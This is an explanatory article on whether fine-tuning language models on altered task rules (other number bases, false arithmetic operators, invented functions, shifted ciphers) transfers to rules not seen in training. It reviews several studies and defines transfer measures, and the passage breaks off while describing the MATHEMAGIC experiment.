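# Fine-tuning language models on altered task rules: does the learning transfer to rules not seen in training?

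## What is an altered-rule task, and what would count as transfer?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It first learns from a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on chosen examples. An altered-rule task (or counterfactual task) is a familiar task with one or more of its usual rules changed, so that the same question has a different correct answer. A common example is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 7+5 is written 13. Other examples are chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and a version of the programming language Python in which the first item of a list has position 1 instead of 0.

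A model that adds correctly in base 10 may have learned how column addition works, or it may have memorized many decimal sums and picked up habits that work only in base 10. Changing the rule, for example by testing the model in base 9, can partly distinguish these explanations, which decimal tests cannot do. Fine-tuning raises the further question of whether a model that has practised base 9 until it does well also gets better at base 8 or base 11, which it never practised.

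The default task is the task under its usual rules, and an altered-rule variant is the same task with a changed rule. The trained variant is the version used in fine-tuning, and a held-out variant is one whose rule never appears there. A stated rule is written in the prompt (the text the model receives). If the rule is unstated, the model has to infer it from examples or have it stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Transfer means improvement on held-out variants that comes from training on a different variant.

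### Tasks as functions of their rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of rules. For the sum 27+62, $f$ is addition, $x$ is the pair of numbers, and $w$ includes the number base. Most text about addition assumes base 10, so base 10 is part of the default $w$. Changing $w$ to another base changes the correct answer but not the general procedure of adding column by column and carrying when a column is full. The tester gives the model the task, the input and the rule in a prompt, then compares its answer with $f_w(x)$.

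If a model has a general way of computing $f$, and $f_w(x)$ is about equally hard under both sets of rules, its accuracy should be about the same under both. A large drop under the altered rule means that part of the default score came from something specific to the default. This argument depends on equal difficulty, which is hard to ensure. The altered rule only has to be less common than the default, not new. Base-9 addition, for example, is an old idea, and pretraining text surely contains some of it.

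A model could also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question that still has different answers under the two rules. For addition, they asked for the number that follows a given number. In base 9 the number after 18 is 20, but a model still counting in decimal will answer 19. In half of the 200 check questions for each base, the given number ended in the base's highest digit, so adding one required a carry. In the other half, it ended in 0. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore still score 50% in a base below ten.

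### What the 2023 models did

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and PaLM-2 (Google) on 11 tasks. For addition, they sampled 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. They tried each prompt with and without a request for a chain of thought, which is a set of written intermediate steps before the final answer. They also tested GPT-4 with in-context learning, in which the model learns a task from worked examples in the prompt and its weights don't change. GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

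| Base | Direct answer | Chain of thought | With 1 worked example | With 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

Without writing any steps, GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right but fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums. It scored 90% on the base-9 comprehension check, so misreading the rule can't explain most of that gap. The weaker models fell further, with Claude dropping from 99.8% in base 10 to 0.2% in base 9. But Claude scored 47.5% on the base-9 check, about what it would get by counting in decimal, so its drop may show only that the instruction had no effect.

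The pattern held outside arithmetic. GPT-4 with a chain of thought judged whether four-move chess openings were legal with 87.8% accuracy on the ordinary board and 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would score 50%. It named the new starting squares of those pieces perfectly. Its accuracy at predicting the output of Python programs fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when list positions started at 1 instead of 0. On most tasks, altered-rule scores stayed above chance, and models that did better on the default task tended to do better on the variants too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum and that a model can do some of both.

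The gains from worked examples make fine-tuning look worth trying. Sixteen examples raised the base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4% and closed the gap between base 8 and base 10. Wu and colleagues interpret the curves for the other three bases as levelling off below the base-10 score. That interpretation fits base 9 best, where going from 8 examples to 16 added only 2.6 points. The same doubling added 7.3 points in base 11, where more examples may have raised the score further. Fine-tuning can use thousands of sums, while a prompt holds a limited number, and it changes the model's weights, so what the model learns lasts beyond a single prompt.

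These results are dated, since the GPT-4 in the table is from March 2023. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every item in a small test of number puzzles, whatever the base. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of eight open reasoning models, which are designed to write long chains of thought. The models added numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, with the base-7 carry rule in the prompt and 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 problem at least once. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of the three-digit base-7 problems on its first attempt and 98% at least once in 32, so it evidently can add in base 7, but not reliably.

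Newer models still make mistakes on multi-step questions when the information they are given conflicts with the default. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on databases that contradict familiar facts, a task related to altering rules. GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not drop on direct lookups, but it fell from 77% to 58% on the hardest questions.

### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target text $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the target likely, one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of a word or number), by minimising

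$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. In a base-9 data set the target for 27+62 might be the bare answer 100, or a worked solution that ends in 100. Data sets of worked solutions usually hold only one or a few per problem, as Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, point out, so SFT concentrates probability on those particular routes to the answer.

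Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Where a program can check the answer, the reward $r(x,y)$ is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard RL algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely. It can't reward an answer that the model never produces, so the model must already get some problems right. The small model that Liu and colleagues tested solved 8% of three-digit base-7 addition problems on the first attempt. In base-7 multiplication of seven digits or more, it produced no correct answer in 32 attempts at each problem. When every answer gets a reward of zero, none beats the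 average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

Neither the loss nor the reward formula has a term for how the model reaches its answer. Quite different internal procedures can produce the same loss or reward on base-9 sums, and their results differ only when the rule changes again.

### One sum, three answers

The answer to 27+62 depends on the base. In base 10, the units add to 9 and the tens to 8, so the answer is 89. In base 9, the units add to nine, which is written 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The tens then add to 2+6+1, which is also nine, so the answer is 100. In base 8, both columns again add to nine, but nine is written 11, so we write 1 and carry 1 each time, and the answer is 111.

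Suppose we fine-tune a model on base 9, then ask it for 27+62 in base 8, stating the base in the prompt. An answer of 111 is correct, under a rule the model never practised in fine-tuning. If it answers 100, it has used base 9 despite the prompt. If it answers 89, it has reverted to ordinary base 10. Any other answer is most likely an arithmetic error.

Models can fall back on the default rule. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model has to add 66 and 50 in base 7. The correct answer is 146. The model writes in its steps that 6+5 leaves a remainder of 4 with 1 to carry, but then answers 116, the decimal sum.

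The sum 27+11 is 38 in both base 10 and base 9, but 40 in base 8, so a model that answers 38 to the base-8 question could be using either of the other two bases. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer in the altered base differs from the decimal one. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models on problems converted to base 9 as an unstated convention, discards a problem if software that reads its numerals as decimal still gets the accepted answer. A transfer test should also exclude problems whose correct answer is the same under the trained variant.

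### What the training could have taught

The least useful outcome is memorisation, in which the model learns that 27+62 is 100 in base 9 but cannot work out 27+63. Testing it on base-9 sums that were not in the training set will expose this. Base 9 has only 72 two-digit numbers, which give 5,184 ordered pairs to add, so a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples can cover most of them. Testers therefore have to hold out specific sums or use longer numbers.

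A model might instead learn one fixed new rule, such as adding in base 9. It then adds correctly in base 9, including sums it has never seen, but keeps using base 9 when the prompt specifies base 8. It may even use base 9 when the prompt specifies base 10, in which case training has damaged its performance on the default task. Training with a frozen prompt, one whose instructions never vary, makes this outcome more likely because the model can ignore the instructions without penalty.

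A model can also use a correction shortcut, working out the default answer, 89, and adjusting it to 100. People do this too. Wu and colleagues give the example of a musician who needs a note from a well-known melody in an unusual key, recalls the note in the usual key and transposes it. The shortcut works only where the altered rule maps neatly back onto the default. In their modified Python, subtracting 1 from everything in square brackets fails because dictionaries use the same brackets with keys that are not positions. For addition, an exact correction exists, but its size depends on the base and on which columns carry. A model that has learned only the base-9 correction will answer 100 to the base-8 question. One that scales the correction to the stated base will answer 111, the same as a model that adds properly. Correct answers on held-out bases therefore don't rule out the shortcut,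 and distinguishing it from proper addition requires examining the chain of thought or the computation inside the network.

The strongest result would be for the model to learn a procedure that takes the rule from the prompt. The model would add column by column and use the base stated in the prompt to decide when to carry. It would answer 89, 100 or 111 depending on that base, and it should also work in bases 7 and 11. Actual models may well combine several of these, for instance by following the prompt on short sums and reverting to the trained base on long ones.

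### Three accuracies and a ratio

Judging transfer requires measuring accuracy on the trained variant (with fresh items), a held-out variant, and the default task. Each is measured before and after fine-tuning. The first shows whether training worked, the second whether the learning transferred to a new rule, and the third how much accuracy the model lost on the default task. Default retention is the share of its earlier default-task accuracy that the model keeps.

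The measurements before training matter as much as the ones after. A model that scores 80% in base 8 after training on base 9 has transferred nothing if it scored 80% to begin with. The transfer ratio puts the two gains on one scale:

$$T = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy after} - \text{held-out accuracy before}}{\text{trained accuracy after} - \text{trained accuracy before}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the held-out variant gained as many points as the trained one. A ratio of 0 means none of the gain carried over, and a negative ratio means training lowered the score on the held-out variant. The numbers in this table are invented.

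| Model | Trained variant (base 9) | Held-out variant (base 8) | Default task (base 10) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 → 90 | 30 → 33 | 99 → 98 | 0.04 |
| B | 20 → 90 | 30 → 79 | 99 → 98 | 0.70 |
| C | 20 → 90 | 30 → 9 | 99 → 40 | −0.30 |
| D | 20 → 25 | 30 → 34 | 99 → 99 | 0.80 |

Model A learned base 9 but nothing else useful. Only Model B shows real transfer. Model C probably answers in base 9 regardless of the prompt, which would explain both the fall in base 8 and the damage in base 10. Model D learned almost nothing. It has the best ratio in the table, but that ratio divides one tiny gain by another.

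So the ratio is hard to interpret without the accuracies used to compute it. It is also sensitive to noise when the trained gain is small. With 50 test items and a true accuracy near 50%, one measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. The ratio is also limited when accuracy on the held-out variant is high before training, because it has little room to improve. If model B had started at 95% in base 8, its ratio could have been at most 0.07.

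Accuracy comparisons have to use the same number of attempts per problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common pattern in which fine-tuning on reasoning problems raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance of at least one success in many attempts. A gain in first-attempt accuracy on held-out rules can therefore mean that the model now more consistently uses a method it already had. That is still a useful kind of transfer, but it is a smaller claim than saying the model learned a new method.

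### What can pass for transfer, or hide it

Two variants of a task are rarely equally hard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 involves an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. They also kept only the base-9 test sums whose answers differ from the decimal ones. The answers differ only if some column carries, so every base-9 test sum had a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit decimal sums have none. This difference can't explain GPT-4's gap between decimal and base 9, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 decimal sums right, including those with carries, but it could matter for a weaker model.

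Learning speed can also differ sharply between bases. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), models were trained on the same arithmetic map with the integers written in different bases. With 2,000 training integers, accuracy on unseen integers reached at least 0.998 in base 6 but only 0.49 in the base-8 run. If a model's base-8 score barely moves after training on base 6, the reason might therefore be that base 8 is harder to learn, not that transfer failed. Experiments can control for this by also training on base 8 and testing on base 6.

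Ordinary arithmetic errors also make results on altered rules harder to interpret. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that the leading models of 2025 lost accuracy on plain decimal addition as the numbers grew longer, and that misaligned digits and failed carries explained most of the errors: 88% for Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dropped carry in base 8 may therefore have nothing to do with the base. *The Table Says Otherwise* notes that low default accuracy also leaves less room for a further drop. A weak model can look robust to altered rules simply because it does badly under the default rules too.

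Familiarity from pretraining is probably the confound most likely to inflate a transfer result. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. In the direct-answer condition, all four models of 2023 scored higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closest to 10. After GPT-4 was shown one solved problem, its base-8 score rose from 60% to 97%, while its base-11 score fell from 57% to 26%. One example is very little to learn from, so the base-8 gain probably came from a skill the model already had. Fine-tuning on base 9 could bring out existing base-8 skill in the same way. The 111 in the worked example is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, and an uncommon held-out base such as 7 or 11 would be a better test.

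Finally, a model can score higher simply by learning the answer format. In ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on some of these puzzles and tested it on 100 others with different rules. The share of output grids with the wrong shape fell from 48% to 34%, while the share of correct solutions rose from 2% to 3%. Most of what transferred was the answer format. The same training would have produced a high transfer ratio on a task where format was the main obstacle.

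The opening of a response can also raise accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues gave small reasoning models the addition prompt from *Reasoning or Reciting?* and forced the response to begin with a word such as "Okay", the models checked their work more and accuracy rose by up to 60%, without any training. Fine-tuning on base 9 might teach a model little more than to begin that way, which would raise its base-8 accuracy too. To control for this, researchers can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the default task, with the same prompt layout, style of worked steps and number of examples, and subtract that copy's gain on the held-out variant from the first copy's gain.

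## Does a model apply a newly trained rule outside the format it was trained in?

The easiest test of generalisation keeps the trained rule and changes only the question's format. For example, a model might learn a false rule for addition from bare expressions such as 4+6, then be asked about a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more. If the model can't apply the rule to the cows, there is little point in testing whether the training helps with a second rule. If it can, the second rule still needs its own test, because the cow question uses the rule the model was trained on.

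Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, using a method they call Misleading Fine-Tuning. They fine-tuned five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 arithmetic problems whose answers follow a false rule. These were bare calculations, written in symbols ("33 × 4") or in words ("42 plus 14"). They then tested the models on word problems, which set the arithmetic in a story, and marked an answer correct if it followed the same false rule.

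The rule is deliberately false because a model that solves ordinary word problems may have seen nearly identical ones in pretraining. Almost no text contains the claim that 4 and 6 make 13, so a model that answers 13 must have learned this from fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues describe two ways a model might solve a word problem $x$. It could first reduce the story to an expression $e = \phi(x)$, such as 4+6, and then compute the answer $y = f(e)$. Or it could go straight from story to answer, $y = h(x)$, by matching the story to similar ones in its pretraining data. Both routes give correct answers to ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on expressions replaces $f$ with a false rule $f_c$, so the model's answers to word problems should change if it uses $f$ to solve them and stay the same if it uses $h$.

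### Two ways to make arithmetic false

Number overloading permutes the digits. In one permutation, each digit from 1 to 8 becomes the next digit up, 9 becomes 1 and 0 stays the same, so 1+1=2 becomes 2+2=3. To work out "42 plus 14", we first translate 42 back to 31 and 14 back to 93. Their sum is 124, which we write as 235. In one test problem, a chef divides 35 potatoes equally among 23 dishes. These numbers stand for 24 potatoes and 12 dishes, so each dish gets 2, which is written as 3.

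Operator overloading leaves the digits alone and changes the operation. The new addition is

$$a\{+\}b = a + b + k$$

where $k$ is a constant. With $k=3$, 4{+}6 is 13. Subtraction has to change as well, or it would no longer undo addition. Adding $-k$ now leaves a number unchanged, as adding 0 ordinarily does. The negative of $b$ is the number that gives $-k$ when we add it to $b$, which is $-2k-b$. Subtracting $b$ means adding its negative, so

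$$a\{-\}b = a + (-2k-b) + k = a - b - k.$$

With $k=3$, a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 ends up with 4+6+3 = 13. If the farmer then sells 6, the new subtraction gives 13−6−3 = 4, the original number. By the same reasoning, if multiplication becomes $a \times b \times k$, division becomes $a/b/k$. Chen and colleagues used $k$ = 3, 5 and 7 for addition and $k$ = 2, 3 and 4 for multiplication, and averaged the results.

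They also required the models to answer without writing any steps. A model that wrote "4 + 6 =" while working on the question about cows would have recreated the training format and could then complete the line as it had learned to. Allowing a chain of thought would probably raise the scores but make them harder to interpret.

### Most models carry the rule over to word problems

With number overloading, the models scored over 90% on test expressions in the trained format and generally over 80% on word problems. An unmodified model would answer the cow problem with 10, which is wrong under the altered rule, so the score before training should be close to zero and nearly all of the 80% should be due to training. The simpler operator rules also carried over to word problems.

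When Chen and colleagues tried to teach the false rules by in-context learning instead of fine-tuning, accuracy on the new format was 0%. They give this result little weight, because it may be sensible for a model not to extend a few false sums to a story.

To separate stronger models from weaker ones, they then trained two Llama models on harder operators. They used about 7,000 examples and altered one operation at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

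| Altered rule | Llama-3.1-8B, expressions | Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | Llama-3.2-3B, expressions | Llama-3.2-3B, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a\{+\}b = a^2+b$ | 93 | 73 | 78 | 16 |
| $a\{+\}b = a^2+a \times b$ | 90 | 72 | 32 | 13 |
| $a\{\times\}b = a \times b+5$ | 99 | 89 | 94 | 65 |
| $a\{\times\}b = a \times b \times b$ | 91 | 80 | 55 | 21 |

When the format changed from expressions to word problems, the larger model kept between 78% and 90% of its accuracy across the four rules, while the smaller model kept between 21% and 69%. On $a^2+b$, the larger model's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and the smaller model's fell by 62. The smaller model's accuracy on expressions poorly predicted its accuracy on word problems. It did far better on $a^2+b$ than on $a^2+a \times b$ when tested on expressions, but solved about the same share of word problems for both rules.

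The order of the numbers may explain part of these gaps. Under $a^2+b$, 4 cows and 6 more make 22 if $a$ is 4 and 40 if $a$ is 6. An expression shows which number comes first, but the model has to infer this from a story. Three of the four rules depend on the order. The smaller model did best on the exception, $a \times b+5$, but that rule is also the closest to ordinary arithmetic.

An early version of the paper suggests that the difference between the two models reflects a "phase change" in how models reason as they get larger. But two model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

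### Do the models "first abstract, then reason"?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models probably reduce a story to an expression before computing the answer. They also raise the objection that, after number overloading, a model might have learned only to translate between digits. Given the potato problem, it would translate 35 and 23 into 24 and 12, solve the story as it always did, and translate the answer back. It could do this without recognising a division, so it could still be using the single-step route $h$ to solve the story.

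The reply to this objection is the operator experiment, in which the digits keep their meanings and the answer depends on the operation. The model has to identify which operation the story requires in order to apply $a+b+k$ to purchases and $a-b-k$ to sales.

This reply answers the digit objection, but with the simple operators a model could still use the correction shortcut, because the altered sum is always the ordinary sum plus a constant. It could solve the cow problem by any method, get 10, and add 3. It would still have to tell sums from differences to know whether to add or subtract the 3, but that requires much less than building the expression 4+6 and applying a new rule to it.

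The harder operators provide more convincing evidence. Under $a^2+b$, the correct answer exceeds the ordinary sum by $a^2-a$, which is 12 for 4 + 6 and 30 for 6 + 4. Both sums are 10, so a model can't work out the correction from the total alone. It needs both numbers and has to identify which one to square. Llama-3.1-8B's 73% score on word problems under this rule is therefore probably the paper's best evidence for abstraction. Llama-3.2-3B scored 16%, which suggests that the smaller model mostly failed to connect the word problems with what it had learned.

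Even the good scores show only that word problems and expressions share some part of the computation and that fine-tuning changed this part, but not that the model forms anything like an expression along the way, as "first abstract, then reason" would require. The early version of the paper also acknowledges that the remaining gaps imply a "non-negligible" amount of memorisation. The word problems were simple, with a few templates for each operation and numbers generally within the range used in training, so the results leave open whether the model would apply the rule to problems with several steps or much larger numbers.

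### Freezing layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. To find out which layers have to change for the model to learn the new rule, Chen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so training could not change their weights. Their first experiment used Phi-3-4B, which has 32 layers.

Freezing the first layers lowered accuracy on expressions and word problems together, and the two stayed within 15 points of each other. With the last layers frozen, the model still learned the false rule for expressions, but its accuracy on word problems fell sharply, and the gap reached 80 points with 27 layers frozen. In the final version of the paper, two models show a gap of this size, although freezing the last layers also lowers accuracy on expressions somewhat.

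The same number of layers stay trainable whether the early or late ones are frozen, so the amount of trainable capacity can't explain the difference. The difference comes from where the trainable layers are. If only the first five are trainable, a model might learn to treat the text around a plus sign differently. That change would miss the word problems, which have no plus sign, because the model presumably hasn't identified buying cows as addition by the fifth layer. Later layers can act on the operation after the model has identified it, whatever the format.

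Chen and colleagues similarly interpret the result as evidence that the deeper layers apply the rule. But the experiment shows only where training can put a rule that works in both formats. When every layer can change, training might spread the rule across the network, and freezing layers can't show how the rule is distributed.

### Pictures and formal logic

Chen and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They first gave each model a short round of ordinary training with about 1,500 examples so that it would answer directly. They then trained its language component on false operator rules using text alone and tested the whole model on pictures of arithmetic problems.

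Qwen2-VL-7B scored 97.1% on text problems under the false rules and 91.5% on pictures. LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 99.8% on text but only 57.8% on pictures. A model that misreads a digit will fail under any rule, so these picture scores should be compared with those under ordinary rules, which were 96.0% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 72.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The false rules therefore lowered picture accuracy by 4.5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and about 15 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, and much of the latter's trouble was with reading the pictures. Pictures are a weaker test of abstraction than stories, because a picture of an expression still contains the expression.

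The evidence from logic is harder to interpret, because a model could score well while ignoring the altered rules. Chen and colleagues used FOLIO, a data set that pairs English statements with logical formulas, and swapped "for all" with "there exists" and "and" with "or", but kept the original answer to every problem. After training on the altered formulas, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.0% on formulas and 68.8% on English premises reworded to match. Llama-3.2-3B scored 67.2% and 62.9%. Both models scored slightly higher on the altered English premises than on the baseline under standard logic (66.2% and 61.3%), which we would not expect if they were overriding a familiar rule.

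### The study tested one false rule at a time

In these experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each false rule and tested it only on that rule. Their results therefore don't show whether learning transfers between rules, and we can't use them to calculate the transfer ratio defined earlier.

The prompts also didn't state the rule or indicate when to use it. A model that had replaced ordinary addition with one fixed alternative would therefore produce the same scores as one that had become better at following altered rules. To distinguish these outcomes for addition, Chen and colleagues could have told both the original model and the copy trained on $k=3$ that sums now come out 5 too high, then compared their answers. The early version of the paper also mentions some damage to ordinary abilities such as everyday conversation.

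### Algorithms learned in Python and written in other languages

Another way to change the format is to switch programming languages, since the same procedure can be written in many of them. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on four algorithms with invented names, using only Python, and then asked for the same algorithms in nine other languages, including JavaScript, C, Rust and Haskell. Each algorithm takes a whole number as input.

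| Name | What it computes | Result for 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| vantril | how many different digits the number has | 3 |
| thulep | its largest digit minus its smallest | 6 |
| kanex | the sum of its digits, with 1 added to each | 20 |
| faromin | the same sum, counting each different digit once | 15 |

Each model learned one algorithm from nine examples, each pairing one of three wordings of the request with one of three Python implementations. Training went through the examples 36 times, updating the weights once per pass. Christensen and colleagues tried three learning rates, which set the size of each update.

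The more capable models learned to write every algorithm in more than one language. As a control, the researchers gave the same training to Pythia-6.9B, an older model trained on little code. It learned to write the algorithm in Python but never wrote it in any other language, even those it knew. Python examples alone are therefore not enough for this transfer, and the model apparently also needs to have linked the languages during its earlier training.

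"More than one language" is a weak standard when there are nine to try, though Christensen and colleagues expect that more careful training would improve the result. The task is also easier than Chen and colleagues' task. A capable coding model can already count the different digits of a number in Rust, so the training only has to teach it that "vantril" means this. The model has no familiar meaning of "vantril" to override, whereas the false addition rules contradict a habit that pretraining has reinforced many times.

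A related experiment by the same researchers changed no weights. They showed a model one program, followed by an instruction to write "the function above". They saved the model's internal state at the 39 tokens of the instruction, inserted it into a prompt that contained no program, and asked for the function in a particular language. They counted only states that had already proved sufficient for a correct program when the model was blocked from rereading the original (81 of 90 for vantril and 50 of 90 for kanex). With these states inserted, Gemma-4-31B wrote a correct program in 80 of 81 attempts for vantril and 42 of 50 for kanex. Without them, it never succeeded.

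When the kanex states from different languages were averaged, Gemma-4-31B wrote a plain digit sum in all ten languages. The average had kept the familiar part of the computation but lost the unusual step of adding 1 to each digit. So the languages may share the ordinary algorithm more robustly than the added step, which is a reason for caution about unusual rules.

### Rules learned as code and applied to numbers

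Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested a larger change in format. They trained models on a function's source code, then asked, without showing the code, for the function's output on particular numbers in a word problem. The functions had nonsense names and were random combinations of arithmetic steps. One, Blaankle, doubles a number and drops any minus sign, so Blaankle of −4 is 8.

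In the main experiment, training had two stages. The model first saw the code of 100 functions with 30 worked examples of each, then the code of another 100 functions with no worked examples. Before training, Qwen3-14B scored zero on the second group, as expected, since the function names meant nothing. After training, it gave correct outputs for that group 37% of the time. It still did better when it could read the code in the prompt.

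Either stage alone had little or no effect. After the second stage alone, the model had seen the code and could run such functions when they were in the prompt, but it did not apply that skill to the code it had seen until it had practised doing so with other functions. Chen and colleagues needed no such practice stage, probably because pretraining text contains many stories next to the sums that solve them but rarely involves running a program from memory. If so, a new rule transfers easily between formats the model has already learned to connect, while transfer between other formats requires training that connects them.

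The second group of functions was not held out, because the training data included their rules as code. Training on the first group taught the model to turn code into behaviour, and that ability carried over to the second. The ability is more general than any single rule, but the model still had to be trained on each new function.

Several details of the training mattered:

- Cook and colleagues had to vary the wording of the prompts that introduced the code, using 20 templates, and found this essential.
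- Models learned better from code than from equivalent descriptions in English, though the difference shrank in larger models.
- In a version with the order reversed, the model first saw the code of all the functions and then practised on worked examples of only some. RL worked better than SFT for the practice stage. SFT at first memorised the worked examples and took longer to improve on the other functions.

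Training on the code of one function was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. This comparison somewhat favours the method because it does not count the first stage of training. It is otherwise fair, since the models trained on worked examples had also been through that stage.

Cook and colleagues also applied the method to ciphers, where it comes closer to a change of rule. They invented three variations on classical ciphers, including the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places (the shift) further along the alphabet. Some shifts, particularly 13, are more common in online examples, so the researchers built a set of worked examples with a similar imbalance. GPT-4o trained on those examples lost accuracy when the shift changed. When GPT-4o was instead trained on ordinary programming problems and then on code for the ciphers, which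 treats the shift as a variable rather than showing one value at a time, its accuracy was more consistent across shifts. A mixture of code and examples worked best.

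## Does training on one number base or cipher shift carry over to others?

Number bases and cipher shifts are convenient for testing transfer because a single number specifies each variant. A researcher can fine-tune a model on base 9 and then test it on base 8, but nobody appears to have published this experiment with a pretrained language model. The nearest arithmetic studies either change much more than the base or train a separate network for each base. Cipher experiments come closer. The most thorough of them found almost no transfer, but its design gave the models no way to find out what a new rule meant.

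### How much the base changes the answer

Let the two numbers have digits $a_1a_0$ and $d_1d_0$. Set $c_0=1$ if the units column carries and $c_0=0$ if it doesn't, and define $c_1$ in the same way for the next column, which we can go on calling the tens. In base $b$, a carry takes $b$ away from its own column and adds 1 to the next, so the digits of the answer are

$$\text{hundreds}=c_1,\qquad \text{tens}=a_1+d_1+c_0-b\,c_1,\qquad \text{units}=a_0+d_0-b\,c_0.$$

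To read this answer as a decimal number, we multiply the digits by 100, 10 and 1, which gives

$$10(a_1+d_1)+(a_0+d_0)+(10-b)(c_0+10c_1).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary decimal sum, so the altered answer exceeds it by $(10-b)(c_0+10c_1)$. In 27+62 both columns carry, so the answer is 89 + 11 = 100 in base 9 and 89 + 22 = 111 in base 8. The table gives the correction for each case and the share of two-digit sums in that case.

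| Columns that carry | Base 9: add | Share of sums | Base 8: add | Share of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 24% | 0 | 24% |
| Units only | 1 | 15% | 2 | 13% |
| Tens only | 10 | 31% | 20 | 32% |
| Both | 11 | 30% | 22 | 30% |

The crudest shortcut would be to add 11 to every base-10 answer. If the tester drops sums whose answer is the same in base 10, this gets 39% of the remaining base-9 sums right, but no base-8 sums, because the correction in base 8 is never 11. Adding 22 instead gets 40% of the remaining base-8 sums right and no base-9 sums.

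A model could also learn the whole base-9 column of the table, adding 1 for a units carry and 10 for a tens carry. It would score 100% in base 9, including on sums it had never seen, but in base 8 it would be right only on sums with no carries. A careful tester removes those sums, so the model's measured accuracy would fall from 100% in base 9 to zero in base 8.

For the shortcut to work in base 8, the model has to change both the size of the correction and the column total at which a carry starts. The sum 27+62 tests only the size, since a column total of nine produces a carry in both base 8 and base 9. In 26+62, both columns add to eight, which produces a carry in base 8 but not in base 9. The correct base-8 answer is 110, but a model that doubled the correction and still carried at nine would answer 88, which is not a valid base-8 numeral. Sorting wrong answers this way would show which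 part of the rule failed to transfer.

### Fine-tuning on altered arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the closest experiment with a pretrained model. Its program takes calculations such as 15+4 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and applies one of nine altered rules. Some rules swap two digits, reverse the order of all the digits or rotate them. Others swap the operators, add a constant to the result, negate it, or keep only its remainder after division. One replaces a number with a trigonometric value, and another writes the result in a different base.

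The base rule applies only to the result. The sum 123+10 is still 133, but the model has to write it as 205 in base 8. It can add in decimal as usual and convert at the end, so the carry formula doesn't apply.

The prompt can state the rule or only give solved examples. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 64% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. It scored 29% with eight examples and no stated rule, and 39% with 512 examples. The ordinary answer is correct for about 20% of the questions, so the model learned little from eight examples.

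O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the model to infer unstated rules. They fine-tuned it on a single rule, all nine, or eight with the ninth held out, using 2,500 sets of eight examples for each rule.

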